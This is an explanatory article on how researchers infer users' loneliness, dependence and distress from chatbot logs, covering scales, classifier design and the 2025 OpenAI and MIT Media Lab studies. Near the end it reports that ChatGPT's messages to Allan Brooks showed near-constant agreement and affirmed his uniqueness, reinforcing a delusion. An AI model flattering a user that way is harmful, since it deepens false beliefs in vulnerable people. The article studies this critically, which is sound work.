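# Inferring users' emotional wellbeing from chatbot conversation logs

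## What does it mean to infer emotional wellbeing from a chat log?

Inferring emotional wellbeing from a conversation log means estimating how a person is feeling and doing from the stored text of their conversations with a chatbot. Companies and academic researchers do this mostly with classifiers, programs that assign labels to text. A classifier might label a conversation as suggesting loneliness or dependence on the chatbot for comfort. Emotional wellbeing is a broad idea, so studies have to narrow it before they can measure it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) narrowed it to loneliness, socialization with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

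### Four claims from one message

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot late one evening: "You're the only one I can talk to." Someone reading the log could draw four claims from this:

- The text contains an affective cue, meaning a sign that emotion is shaping the exchange.
- The writer is lonely.
- The writer is getting lonelier.
- The chatbot is the cause.

Each claim in this list needs evidence that the one above it does not, and it is easy to move from the first claim to the last without noticing.

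A cue is a property of the text, so a reader can establish that it is present from the text alone. Readers can still make mistakes, for example when the user is drafting dialogue for a novel or keeping a surprise party secret from the rest of the household. A few lines of context usually resolve the question, and when they don't, two readers can at least compare their judgments.

Loneliness is a state of the person, but the log holds only what the person typed. Someone with close friends can write a lonely-sounding message on a bad night, while a very lonely person may use the chatbot only for spreadsheets. Inferring loneliness from such messages requires a measure from outside the log, normally the person's own answers to a questionnaire, and evidence that people who write such messages tend to give lonelier answers. Even then, the result is a tendency in a group. Phang and colleagues likewise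 treated their labels as descriptive statistics about how users talk, not as precise readings of individual conversations.

Showing that a person's wellbeing has changed requires measuring it at least twice with the same instrument. A rising number of loneliness cues in the log is a poor substitute. The person may feel lonelier, but they may also have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot, or have stopped using it for work, so that personal talk fills a larger share of the log.

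To conclude that a chatbot caused a decline in someone's wellbeing, we must also know what would have happened without it. A breakup or a move to a new city could cause the same decline, and the person may have turned to the chatbot because they were already lonely. Phang and colleagues saw affective cues increase over time in a small group of heavy users, but could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives caused the increase. A randomized controlled trial can better isolate the chatbot's effect, but only for the conditions it compares. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial could compare the versions but could not show how using a chatbot at all affects loneliness.

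### How psychologists measure the states

Fang and colleagues define loneliness as the subjective experience of isolation, however much company a person has. Emotional dependence on a chatbot means needing it emotionally and feeling distress without it. Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life. Distress is the least precise of these terms. It covers sadness, anxiety, hopelessness and more, and researchers tend to measure a specific part of it, such as depressive symptoms.

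Researchers usually measure emotional wellbeing with a self-report scale, a fixed set of questions whose answers combine into one score. The score places a person on a range but is not a diagnosis. It is hard to interpret without knowing the range, the answer options and the period the questions cover. The table gives these for five common scales, using Fang and colleagues' versions of the dependence and problematic use scales.

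| Scale | What it measures | Items | Score | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form (ULS-8) | Loneliness | 8 | Total 8–32, or average 1–4 | None stated |
| Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | Contact and closeness with relatives and friends | 6 | Total 0–30, or average 0–5 | Past month for contact; past week in the trial |
| Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), craving part | Emotional dependence | 5 | Average 1–5 | None stated |
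| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | Problematic use | 11 | Average 1–5 | None stated |
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) | Depressive symptoms | 8 | Total 0–24 | Past two weeks |

One of the loneliness scale's eight items, "There is no one I can turn to", is very nearly the invented message. A person could answer "often" to it, "never" to the other five negative statements, and "often" to the two positive ones, about being outgoing and finding company when wanted. Once the positive items are reversed, as the scoring requires, this person averages about 1.4 on a range of 1 to 4, where 1 is the least lonely. Someone can therefore write such a message sincerely and still have a low loneliness score.

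The scale's scores correlate at 0.91 with those of the original 20-item version, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*. The scale leaves out the word "lonely" to reduce bias in the answers, as *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees* notes. Comparing scores across studies takes some care because the same number can stand for different answers. A 3 meant "sometimes" in the chatbot trial but "often" in *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness*, a study of older adults.

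On the Lubben scale, respondents report how many relatives and how many friends they have heard from, could confide in and could call on for help. A total below 12 indicates social isolation, which *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains as having, on average, fewer than two people available for each of these purposes. The standard questions about contact cover the past month, as in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. Fang and colleagues shortened this to the past week, which suits a four-week trial but makes the usual cut-off harder to apply. Using this scale alongside the loneliness scale lets researchers distinguish loneliness from a lack of social contact.

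Emotional dependence is harder, because the scale comes from research on human relationships. Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) tested it on 762 people, some of them emotionally dependent on others, and treats some dependence as normal, considering it pathological only when it causes excessive suffering. The full scale has two parts: submission to the other person, and craving for them. Fang and colleagues used the craving part and replaced the person with the chatbot, as in "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." A programmer on a deadline might agree for reasons unrelated to emotion. The change therefore raises a question of validity, which is whether the scale still measures what it is said to measure. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* describes a more cautious adaptation for adolescents, in which five experts reviewed the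 rewritten items. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, instead developed a new five-item scale with 5,855 participants, designed to separate emotional dependence from task use and time spent.

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is based on ideas from research on digital addiction. Its statements concern lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and hiding one's use from family. One of them, about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, also describes ordinary affective use, so a person who merely seeks comfort scores some points for problematic use. The eleven items also may not measure a single trait. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave a translation to 301 adults and judged it valid. The answers were highly consistent, but the single-trait model fitted them poorly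 by the usual standards (a comparative fit index of 0.82, where researchers commonly look for at least 0.90).

The PHQ-8 is by far the best established of the five. Respondents report how often each of eight symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep or trouble concentrating, has bothered them over the past two weeks. A score of 5 to 9 means mild symptoms and 20 or more means severe ones, and 10 is the usual cut-off for probable depression. The scale omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't directly measure suicide risk, the danger that worries chatbot companies most. *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes* used it with people in a digital mental health program that includes a relational agent, a chatbot designed to build rapport. It compared scores at the start and at week 8, and a claim about change needs this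 kind of repeated measurement.

These scales can also be wrong. As Fang and colleagues point out, they rely on people answering accurately and honestly, which people do not always do.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Researchers judge a classifier much as they judge a screening questionnaire such as the PHQ-8. According to *PHQ-8 Days*, a cutoff of 10 or more correctly classifies 88% of people with major depression and 88% of people without it.

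If 10 of 100 people have major depression, the base rate is 10%. The questionnaire flags about 9 of those 10. The share of real cases it finds is its recall (medical papers call it sensitivity), here 88%. It also wrongly flags about 11 of the other 90, so only 9 of the 20 people flagged have the condition. The share of flagged cases that are real is the precision, here 45%.

If only one person in the 100 is depressed, the same questionnaire flags about 12 people who are not, and at most one who is. This matters for chatbot logs because the conditions of most concern are likely to be rare. Accuracy alone is also a bad guide, because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99 of these 100 people.

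AUROC, another common measure, applies to classifiers that give each person a score instead of a yes or no. With 10 depressed people and 90 others, there are 900 ways to pair one of each, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the depressed person has the higher score. An AUROC of 0.8 means the depressed person scores higher in 720 pairs, compared with about 450 from guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on how common depression is, so a classifier can have a high AUROC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

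The PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, also makes errors. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* reports a pooled analysis that compared the PHQ-8 with diagnostic interviews and found that its sensitivity and specificity were both 86%. A classifier that reproduced PHQ-8 results perfectly would reproduce those errors too.

### The social media precedent

Researchers inferred mental states from online text well before chatbots became popular. For more than a decade, they have used the language of social media posts and users' activity patterns to predict personality, as well as major depression and other conditions. Early systems counted words from prepared lists or used hand-built features such as posting times, but language models can now work from the raw text.

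The known weakness of this work is its labels. Researchers need to know who is depressed to train and test a system, but clinical interviews are slow and expensive. Many therefore used a measurable proxy, such as a user's own mention of a diagnosis or participation in a depression forum. A system trained on such labels learns to recognize people who talk about depression online. They only partly overlap with people who have depression, and high accuracy against the proxy does not measure how far the two groups differ.

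Better labels help but do not remove the problem. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents and had the models predict the adolescents' own answers to eight questionnaires. With the better of two search methods, the correlation between predictions and answers was 0.38 for how often the adolescents discussed mental health online and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Both correlations are modest, and both are for things that show up visibly in messages. For felt support, belonging, sleep disturbance and problematic internet use, the correlations were around zero or negative.

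When friends had sent kind messages, the models often concluded that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent reported otherwise. Some predictions also looked more accurate than they were. On belonging, the models scored about 75% on a measure of closeness to the true answer, yet placed the adolescent in the right quarter of the scale less than a third of the time. On most of the questionnaires, the predictions varied less than the real answers. A system that guesses near the average for everyone will seldom be far off, but it will be little help in identifying who is struggling.

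### What is different about a chatbot log

A chatbot log is private, like the Instagram messages, so people may say things in it that they would not say publicly. It can also run for months, which makes it possible to look for trends. But the Instagram archives contained many messages from other people, including friends offering comfort or picking fights. A chatbot log includes friends only when the user mentions them, so a log that never mentions friends is weak evidence that the user has none.

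The largest difference is that the user is talking to the product under study. The chatbot writes half the log, and some classifiers label that half, for instance when the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. Phang and colleagues caution that a model with an engaging personality may express more affection whatever the user does. A warm exchange may therefore reflect the company's settings as much as the user's feelings. The company also holds the logs, decides what to look for in them, and has a commercial interest in the results.

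### Who makes these inferences, and for what

Academic and company researchers use the labels to study how common affective use is across a population and which users account for most of it. Their findings can still be useful when many individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors are not more common in one group than in another.

Errors matter more in safety monitoring because the results affect how a particular person is treated. Fang and colleagues hope that the patterns they found will help platforms recognize vulnerable users. A platform that does so must decide how many false alarms it will accept for each real case, and that number can be large when few users are vulnerable.

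Product teams can use the same labels to compare versions of a chatbot or to adjust its behavior. Fang and colleagues suggest a chatbot that grows more emotionally distant the more a person uses it, and encourages that person to spend time with other people. Because this rule treats heavy use as a sign of trouble, it would make the chatbot more distant toward some users who are doing fine.

Finally, a developer can use the labels to train the chatbot, rewarding replies that a classifier scores as healthy. The classifier's mistakes then affect how the chatbot responds to everyone who uses it, including people whose conversations nobody analyzed.

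## How does a classifier turn a conversation into a label?

Most classifiers in this field are general-purpose language models. A researcher writes a question about the text, such as whether the user is seeking comfort, puts both in a prompt, and records the model's short answer as the label. The researcher doesn't have to train a new model, so the wording of the question largely determines what the label means.

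One well-documented example, EmoClassifiersV1, is a set of 25 such questions that OpenAI built for its study with the MIT Media Lab. Phang and colleagues based the questions on earlier research and on data that included the red teaming of GPT-4o, in which testers tried to make the model behave badly.

### Two tiers of questions

Five top-level classifiers check the conversation as a whole for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. Their definitions are broad. Language "suggestive of" isolation is enough for the loneliness label, and a hint that the user relies on the model for emotional support is enough for potential dependence.

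Twenty sub-classifiers below them detect specific cues. Twelve label the user's messages for cues such as seeking support or affectionate language. Six label the chatbot's messages for cues such as pet names. The other two label an exchange, meaning a user message and the reply to it. One of them detects talk of a relationship title such as "girlfriend" or "husband".

Each sub-classifier is linked to one or more top-level classifiers and runs only if at least one of them returns a yes. Otherwise the program records a no without querying the model. This saves a lot of computation, since many ChatGPT conversations have little emotional content. Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation. Running all 25 classifiers on every conversation would have taken more than 75 million classifications.

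Running a sub-classifier only on conversations that the top-level classifiers flag saves work but lowers recall. Suppose the top-level classifiers catch 80% of the conversations in which someone asks for comfort, and the sub-classifier for seeking support recognizes 90% of those that reach it. Together they find 72%, and even a perfect sub-classifier would raise that only to 80%. The missed users may also differ from the rest, because distress hidden behind jokes or a practical question is harder to detect than distress expressed openly.

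The late-night message "You're the only one I can talk to" would probably get a yes for both loneliness and potential dependence. The user-message classifiers would then run, and those for alleviating loneliness and for preferring the chatbot to people might well come out positive too. An analyst who treated these four labels as separate pieces of evidence would be counting one sentence four times.

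### What goes into the prompt

The classifiers share one template. It begins with the general task of analyzing the emotional content of chatbot conversations, followed by the classifier's name, its question and some general rules. If the user wants help with a fictional story or an image, the story or the image description doesn't count. The answer is no for text without emotional content, and it may also be no for an extremely short message. The excerpt comes next, with asterisks marking the message to label and earlier messages included only as context. The template ends with the question again and an instruction to answer yes, no or unsure.

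In the sample excerpt, a user calls ChatGPT a best friend, and ChatGPT replies "Neat!" The question is whether the reply contains a pet name. The right answer is no, even though the user's message was affectionate.

The table paraphrases four of the definitions.

| Classifier | Text it labels | Question | Guidance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleviating Loneliness | User message | Is the user seeking company or relief from loneliness? | Signs include looking for conversation and calling the chatbot a friend |
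| Distress from Unavailability | User message | Are there signs of dependency, such as distress when the chatbot doesn't respond? | Signs include frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose |
| Pet Name | Chatbot message | Does the message use a pet name, such as "honey" or "baby"? | None |
| Expression of Desire | Chatbot message | Does the chatbot express a personal wish for a specific outcome? | "I want to help you with your problem" counts; "I hope you have a great day!" does not |

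Some of these questions require the model to infer more than others. A pet name appears in the text itself, but for Alleviating Loneliness the model has to infer why the user is writing. Read literally, Distress from Unavailability also covers a programmer who swears at ChatGPT for producing broken code, so a high activation rate on that classifier could come from emotional dependence or from frustration at work.

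The answer "unsure" also needs a rule, because an activation rate counts only yeses. Treating every "unsure" as a no protects precision but misses some real cases. Checking the unsure cases again is another option, though it takes more work. *Empath* (2026), a study of emotion in crisis counseling conversations, uses a three-stage procedure whose later stages process only examples that are still unresolved or uncertain.

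After the early results from V1, the OpenAI team wrote a larger set, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers. Each one pairs a question with clarifying criteria, and both have optional rewordings. An analyst can run several wordings through the model and compare the answers, which should catch errors caused by a particular phrasing, but not errors the model makes under every wording. Each V2 classifier also has its own set of examples for checking accuracy. V2 lacks V1's top-level filter and has twice as many questions, so Phang and colleagues ran it only on the conversations from the randomized trial and used V1 for most of their analysis. OpenAI's *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025) is public code under the MIT license, so other researchers can reuse it.

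### From messages to users

A conversation counts as positive if V1 labels any of its messages positive. A user's activation rate is the share of their conversations that are positive.

This rule produces more false positives as conversations get longer. If a sub-classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a conversation of *n* messages with no real cue has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of being wrongly labeled positive. That chance is about 10% for 10 messages and about 63% for 100.

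Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes a role-play for a confession will probably make the same mistake on the next message, so errors concentrate in some conversations. In the extreme case, where the model gets either every message in a conversation wrong or none, the share of conversations wrongly labeled positive stays at 1% however long they are. The true share for 100-message conversations would be between 1% and 63%.

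The bias matters because heavy users tend to have longer conversations. Two people could express affection at the same low rate per message, and the one who has longer conversations would still have the higher activation rate. A study could then find a link between heavy use and affective use that comes partly from its counting rule.

Phang and colleagues offer a correction. Take a conversation with *N* labeled messages, *m* of them positive, and let *K* be the length of a standard conversation. If *N* is smaller than *K*, the old rule applies, and the score is 1 if any message is positive and 0 if none is. Otherwise the score is

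1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *K* messages drawn at random from the conversation include no positive one. The score is therefore the chance that they include at least one.

If *K* is set to 10, for example, a 100-message conversation with one positive message scores 0.10 instead of 1, and one with five positive messages scores about 0.42. If errors were independent and occurred in 1% of messages, a 100-message conversation without real cues would score about 0.10 on average, the same as a 10-message conversation. The correction therefore removes the effect of length but not the errors themselves. It also lowers the scores of conversations with real cues, so a 100-message conversation with a single plea for help would score 0.10 too. That is acceptable when comparing groups but dangerous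 when the aim is to notice a person in crisis.

Phang and colleagues applied the correction to the trial's conversations and found broadly the same pattern across light and heavy users, although the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before. Length therefore explains part of their high rates, but apparently not all. The main results use the unadjusted scores, which are simpler to interpret.

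For the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users, the team used a variant of V1 in which the model judged each whole conversation in a single query. Each classifier can then err only once per conversation rather than once per message, so the arithmetic above no longer applies. The main risk becomes low recall, since a model reading a hundred messages at once may overlook one brief cue. The variant also makes the platform and the trial harder to compare, because a gap between their activation rates could come from the difference in method.

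The same message labels can produce different rates depending on whether the unit is a conversation or a message. Fang and colleagues applied V1 to the same trial but reported the share of messages rather than conversations. A user might have 19 conversations of 10 messages each and one of 100 messages, with a single positive message in the long one. This user's activation rate is 5% by conversation and about 0.3% by message. Both rates are correct, but a reader comparing them would think they described different people.

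### Severity levels

A yes-or-no label puts mild fondness and desperate attachment in the same category. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used a graded scheme instead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which reliance on an AI might distort what people believe, value or do. They also rated conditions that could make such distortion more likely, including attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and the user's vulnerability. Each condition has four levels, which the table condenses.

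| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Task-focused, with no emotional bond | The AI is one tool among many | Stable, with good judgment and adequate support |
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but independent self-worth | Habitual checking or some discomfort without the AI | Some stress, but good coping and intact support |
| Moderate | Strong bond that stands in for relationships | Difficulty functioning without the AI, and distress when it is unavailable | Acute distress, major disruption or impaired decision-making |
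| Severe | Identity bound up with the AI ("I don't know who I am without you") | Unable to function without the AI | Acute crisis or imminent danger |

The levels let a company set aside ordinary fondness and focus on the cases that might need a response. "You're the only one I can talk to" could count as moderate attachment, since that level's examples include "you understand me better than anyone".

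But these definitions describe the person more than the text. If a user only asks for help with a spreadsheet, the classifier will presumably label their vulnerability "none", which is defined as being stable and having adequate support. A safer reading of "none" is "no sign of vulnerability in this conversation".

In Sharma and colleagues' study, the smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 first removes conversations with little bearing on the study, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user shows malicious intent. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 then rates the rest. The researchers found that the screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so about one in ten of these never reached the stronger model. V1's top-level tier has the same weakness. Excluding malicious users makes sense in a study of whether AI undermines people's autonomy,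 but a safety team that used the same filter might miss someone who is both in distress and threatening others.

### Scores and cutoffs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), a group led from Stanford University, instead had a model score each message and decided afterwards which scores counted as positive. Their paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, uses the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbot use. The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes (named features that a message can have) and cut them to 28 over several rounds of revision. The codes cover both user behavior, such as expressing isolation or suicidal thoughts, and chatbot behavior, such as claiming to be sentient.

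For each code, the model receives one target message, the three messages before it, a description of the code, and up to 12 examples that do or do not fit, with reasons. It must return, in order, a short rationale, the exact quotes that support its decision, and a score from 0 to 10, where 5 is borderline. The quotes let a human check the label quickly.

The code for isolation, for example, covers only explicit statements of feeling alone, misunderstood or cut off. One of its examples is "I have no one to talk to". Working remotely doesn't count because it isn't a stated feeling, and "I was really isolated" doesn't count because it is about the past. The late-night message would probably score high, but the code would give no score to a user who stopped mentioning friends six months ago. It stays closer to what the user wrote than V1, which looks for language suggestive of loneliness, but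 it also misses more lonely people.

For most codes, a score of 7 or more counts as positive. For the codes about harm and a few others, Moore and colleagues raised the cutoff to 9 to improve precision. Researchers can change a cutoff without rerunning the model, so they can check how much a result depends on it. The scores are not probabilities, so a 7 does not mean that seven in ten such messages are real cases. Researchers also need to use human labels to check the assumption that higher scores bring higher precision.

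Even with a high cutoff, the labels were not safe to use alone for the most serious codes. Two of the researchers read every message that the tool had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and kept only those they confirmed. This check removes false positives, but it cannot find a message that hints at suicide in a euphemism and scores below the cutoff. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool for broad statistics or for filtering messages before people read them. When human readers judged that a randomly chosen message did not fit a code, the tool still flagged it 11.8% of the time, averaged over all the codes. If errors at that rate were independent and one flagged message were enough to mark a conversation, about 71% of 10-message conversations without real cues would be wrongly marked.

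### Counting words

The older method is to count words from prepared lists. It might, for example, measure what percentage of a text's words are first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me", "my"). Psychologists have found that people with depression tend to use more of these pronouns, and more absolutist words such as "always", "never" and "completely". Other lists give words positive or negative values, which the method combines into a sentiment score for the text.

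Counting words takes little compute and always produces the same score for the same text, and anyone can check how that score was reached. Language models are less stable. Phang and colleagues note that their classifiers' performance depends on the model that runs them, so switching to a newer model can change the activation rates even if the users have not changed.

Word counts are weak evidence because they ignore what a sentence means. "You're the only one I can talk to" has eight words, including one first-person pronoun. It has no word for sadness, and a list of absolute words such as "always" and "never" would not match anything in it. Chatbot logs add another problem, because much of the text is not the user speaking about themselves. A cover letter is full of "I" and "my" whatever the applicant's mood.

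Fang and colleagues used word counts alongside V1 to compare two voice versions of ChatGPT, one instructed to be emotionally engaging and one to be neutral. Users of the engaging voice used more self-referring and reflective words, but users of the neutral voice used emotional words at least as often. An analyst with only one of these word lists could have concluded that either voice made people open up more, depending on the list. Word counts are probably most useful as a check on a language model's labels, since the two methods are likely to make different mistakes.

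### Context, voice and language

All these methods depend on what text the model receives. The Stanford tool's three earlier messages are enough to interpret "yes, every night" as an answer to a question about crying, but not to reveal that the user set up a role-play forty messages ago. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a system that gives the model the full preceding dialogue at every turn and has it score each message several times. The system looks for parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond with someone or something that cannot return it. The extra context should help because such a bond builds up over many messages. Repeated scoring reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but doesn't correct an error it makes every time.

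Fiction is still hard to classify even when the classifier is given the whole conversation. V1's template excludes stories that the user is writing, which prevents many false alarms. But one participant in Moore and colleagues' study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A classifier that followed this rule could keep excluding the participant's messages as fiction long after the participant had stopped seeing them as fiction.

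Context can also come from a user's other conversations. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a language model first summarized everything a user had discussed, and the classifier then received that summary along with the conversation to label. The labels in that study described what people used AI for, not how they felt. If the same method were used to label emotion, the summary could show that the writer of a lonely message is a novelist, or has dinner with friends every week. But if the summary describes a user as lonely, the classifier may also label conversations as lonely that it would otherwise have labeled neutral, which would make the user's record seem more consistent than it is.

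Very short messages cause a smaller version of the same problem. *Empath* removes one-letter yes-or-no feedback and opening messages such as "Hi" before labeling, because they would get unreliable neutral labels and distort the statistics. V1 lets the model answer "no" for such messages, so its count of "no" answers mixes messages that show no emotion with messages too short to show any.

A classifier that reads a transcript of a voice conversation can't use the speaker's tone. Phang and colleagues analyzed text transcripts of Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature in which a single model takes in speech and replies in speech. In a transcript, "I'm fine" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. ChatGPT receives the audio, so it may respond gently to a shaking voice, and the transcript will then show a gentle reply to an ordinary remark. Software can also label tone directly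 from audio. Fang and colleagues used a speech-emotion program called emotion2vec, which rated ChatGPT's engaging voice as happier than its neutral one, but that result describes how ChatGPT sounded, not how its users felt.

Phang and colleagues narrowed the population further by analyzing only English conversations, and for part of their work they kept only heavy users with more than 80% of their conversations in English. Their activation rates therefore do not cover people who confide in a chatbot in Hindi or Portuguese. An English filter would also remove the emotional conversations of bilingual users who work in English but switch to their first language when upset.

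Studies can include other languages, but the labels are harder to check. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* applied English prompts to conversations in many languages, while the people who checked the labels read English translations. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the human reader also judged Urdu and Portuguese conversations in translation. If a translation turns an idiom for despair into a remark about tiredness, the reader cannot notice the error. The ChatGPT study's label for "expressing", as opposed to asking or doing, was uncertain enough that the study treats the resulting share as a noisy upper bound. Some rules also have to change with the language. *Empath* ignores openings of fewer than three words in some of its statistics, but needs a separate limit of three characters for Chinese, Japanese and Korean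 text written without spaces.

### Labels on the chatbot's words

Eight of V1's 20 sub-classifiers depend wholly or partly on what the chatbot wrote. In the trial, the engaging voice triggered the classifiers for chatbot messages more often than the neutral voice did, which is expected, since it was instructed to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. Phang and colleagues did not find the same difference in the classifiers for user messages. A combined score for emotional content would have suggested that the engaging voice made users more emotional, even though the clearest difference was in ChatGPT's own replies.

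Small changes in a model's wording can have the same effect. "I want to help you with your problem" counts as an expression of desire in V1, and it is nearly a stock phrase for chatbots. If an update made ChatGPT drop the phrase, the activation rate would fall across millions of conversations even if the users hadn't changed. Anyone tracking the rate over time needs to know when the company changed the model.

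These labels are useful for judging the chatbot's conduct. Fang and colleagues wrote 18 more classifiers for this purpose, covering behaviors such as responding with empathy, suggesting time with other people and failing to offer support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, used OpenAI's public classifiers to examine the log of Allan Brooks, whose long exchange with ChatGPT had reinforced a delusion. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. According to Fortune (2025), Adler argued that OpenAI should have been able to flag some of this behavior while it was happening. The percentages support his point about ChatGPT, but they don't measure how its messages affected Brooks.

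## What did the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies of 2025 do and find?

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of emotional engagement with ChatGPT. In the first, OpenAI ran its classifiers over ordinary users' conversations and surveyed some of those users. The second was a randomized controlled trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks.

On the platform, affective cues were rare for most users and very common for a few. In the trial, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up somewhat worse off on all four outcomes. Neither talking instead of typing nor the topic the researchers assigned made a significant difference. That last result comes from the paper's October 2025 revision. The first version reported several differences between voice and text and between topics, and press coverage from spring 2025 relies on that version.

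### Who was in the platform study

Phang and colleagues studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode because they expected live speech to encourage affective use more than typing does. Each day they added the 1,000 users who sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users", who stayed in the group until the study ended. The control group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. The results therefore describe voice users, many of whom used the feature extremely heavily, rather than ChatGPT users in general.

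Classifiers labeled roughly 3 million conversations, which no person read. OpenAI's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That figure is probably the number of classifications, 36 million, rounded up, so the summary makes the dataset sound roughly 12 times larger than it was.

In mid-November 2024, OpenAI also showed both groups a pop-up survey of 11 multiple-choice questions, which users could ignore. It received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. The pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so the survey missed people who never opened the website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

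The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Power users also expected to be a little more upset if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed. Control users were slightly more likely to rely on it for information and to enjoy casual conversations with it. Very heavy voice use therefore appears to be a weak sign of attachment, perhaps because people also use voice to practice a language or to get help while cooking.

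### A few users produce most of the cues

Power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often than control users' did, and triggered some more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues cite the classifiers for pet names, expressions of desire, and demands on the user as examples of these larger gaps. All three label the chatbot's messages, so the gaps show that ChatGPT talked differently with its heaviest users, possibly because some of them asked it to. They are weaker evidence of how those users felt.

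The team studied individual users by looking at the roughly 6,000 power users who chatted mostly in English. For most classifiers, most of these users had a positive label in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users had positive labels regularly, and a small number had them in more than half of their conversations.

This pattern is hard to see in an average. Suppose 90 of 100 users have an activation rate of 0.5% and the other ten have a rate of 40%. The average is about 4.5%, though no user has a rate near that. If the rate of the ten heavy users then rose to 50%, the average would rise by only one percentage point. Phang and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the most engaged users directly, because any harm to them might not show up in figures for the whole platform.

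It is less clear how many people are in this small group, because the team sorted users separately for each classifier. The top tenth for seeking support may differ from the top tenth for affectionate language, so there could be one small group that does all of these things or several groups that each do one. Some overlap is likely, since a single top-level label allows several sub-classifiers to run. Custom Instructions, a setting in which users tell ChatGPT how to respond, did not explain the pattern, because users with and without them had similar activation rates.

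About 400 of the English-speaking users had also answered the survey, and those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have higher activation rates.

### Falling, flat and rising use

OpenAI followed the power users for about three months. For each user and classifier, the team calculated the share of each day's conversations in which the classifier detected a cue, then fitted a straight line to those shares. A positive slope meant that the cue was appearing in a growing share of the person's conversations. The analysis covered only people who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, roughly half of the group.

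Most users' activation rates fell, stayed near zero or barely changed, while a small group's clearly rose. The study offers little evidence that heavy voice users generally become more emotional with ChatGPT, at least over a few months.

A straight line can hide important changes, though. If someone relied on ChatGPT during two terrible weeks in the middle of the study and then recovered, the line would be almost flat. Daily shares are also noisy, because the share on a day with one conversation can only be 0% or 100%.

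Another problem is that people entered the study on a day when they were among the heaviest users in the world, so some decline afterward was likely anyway. Phang and colleagues also point out that they began observing people only after they had become heavy users. If attachment grows mostly in the first weeks, the study would have missed it.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 2,539 adults in the United States through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, and 981 completed the study. Each participant received a special ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who completed the study were paid $100.

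The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three modalities and one of three daily tasks, which made nine conditions.

| | Condition | What participants got |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text | ChatGPT with Advanced Voice Mode turned off |
| | Neutral voice | A formal, efficient voice that kept its distance |
| | Engaging voice | A lively voice that expressed feelings and reflected the user's |
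| Task | Personal | A daily prompt such as reflecting on a treasured memory |
| | Non-personal | A daily prompt such as learning to budget |
| | Open-ended | No prompt |

Apart from the daily task, people could use their accounts as they liked. They had 31,857 conversations, about 32 each. Before the trial, the researchers publicly registered their two main questions, which were whether modality and task would affect loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use. Registering questions in advance makes it harder to find a striking result in the data and then claim the trial was designed to look for it.

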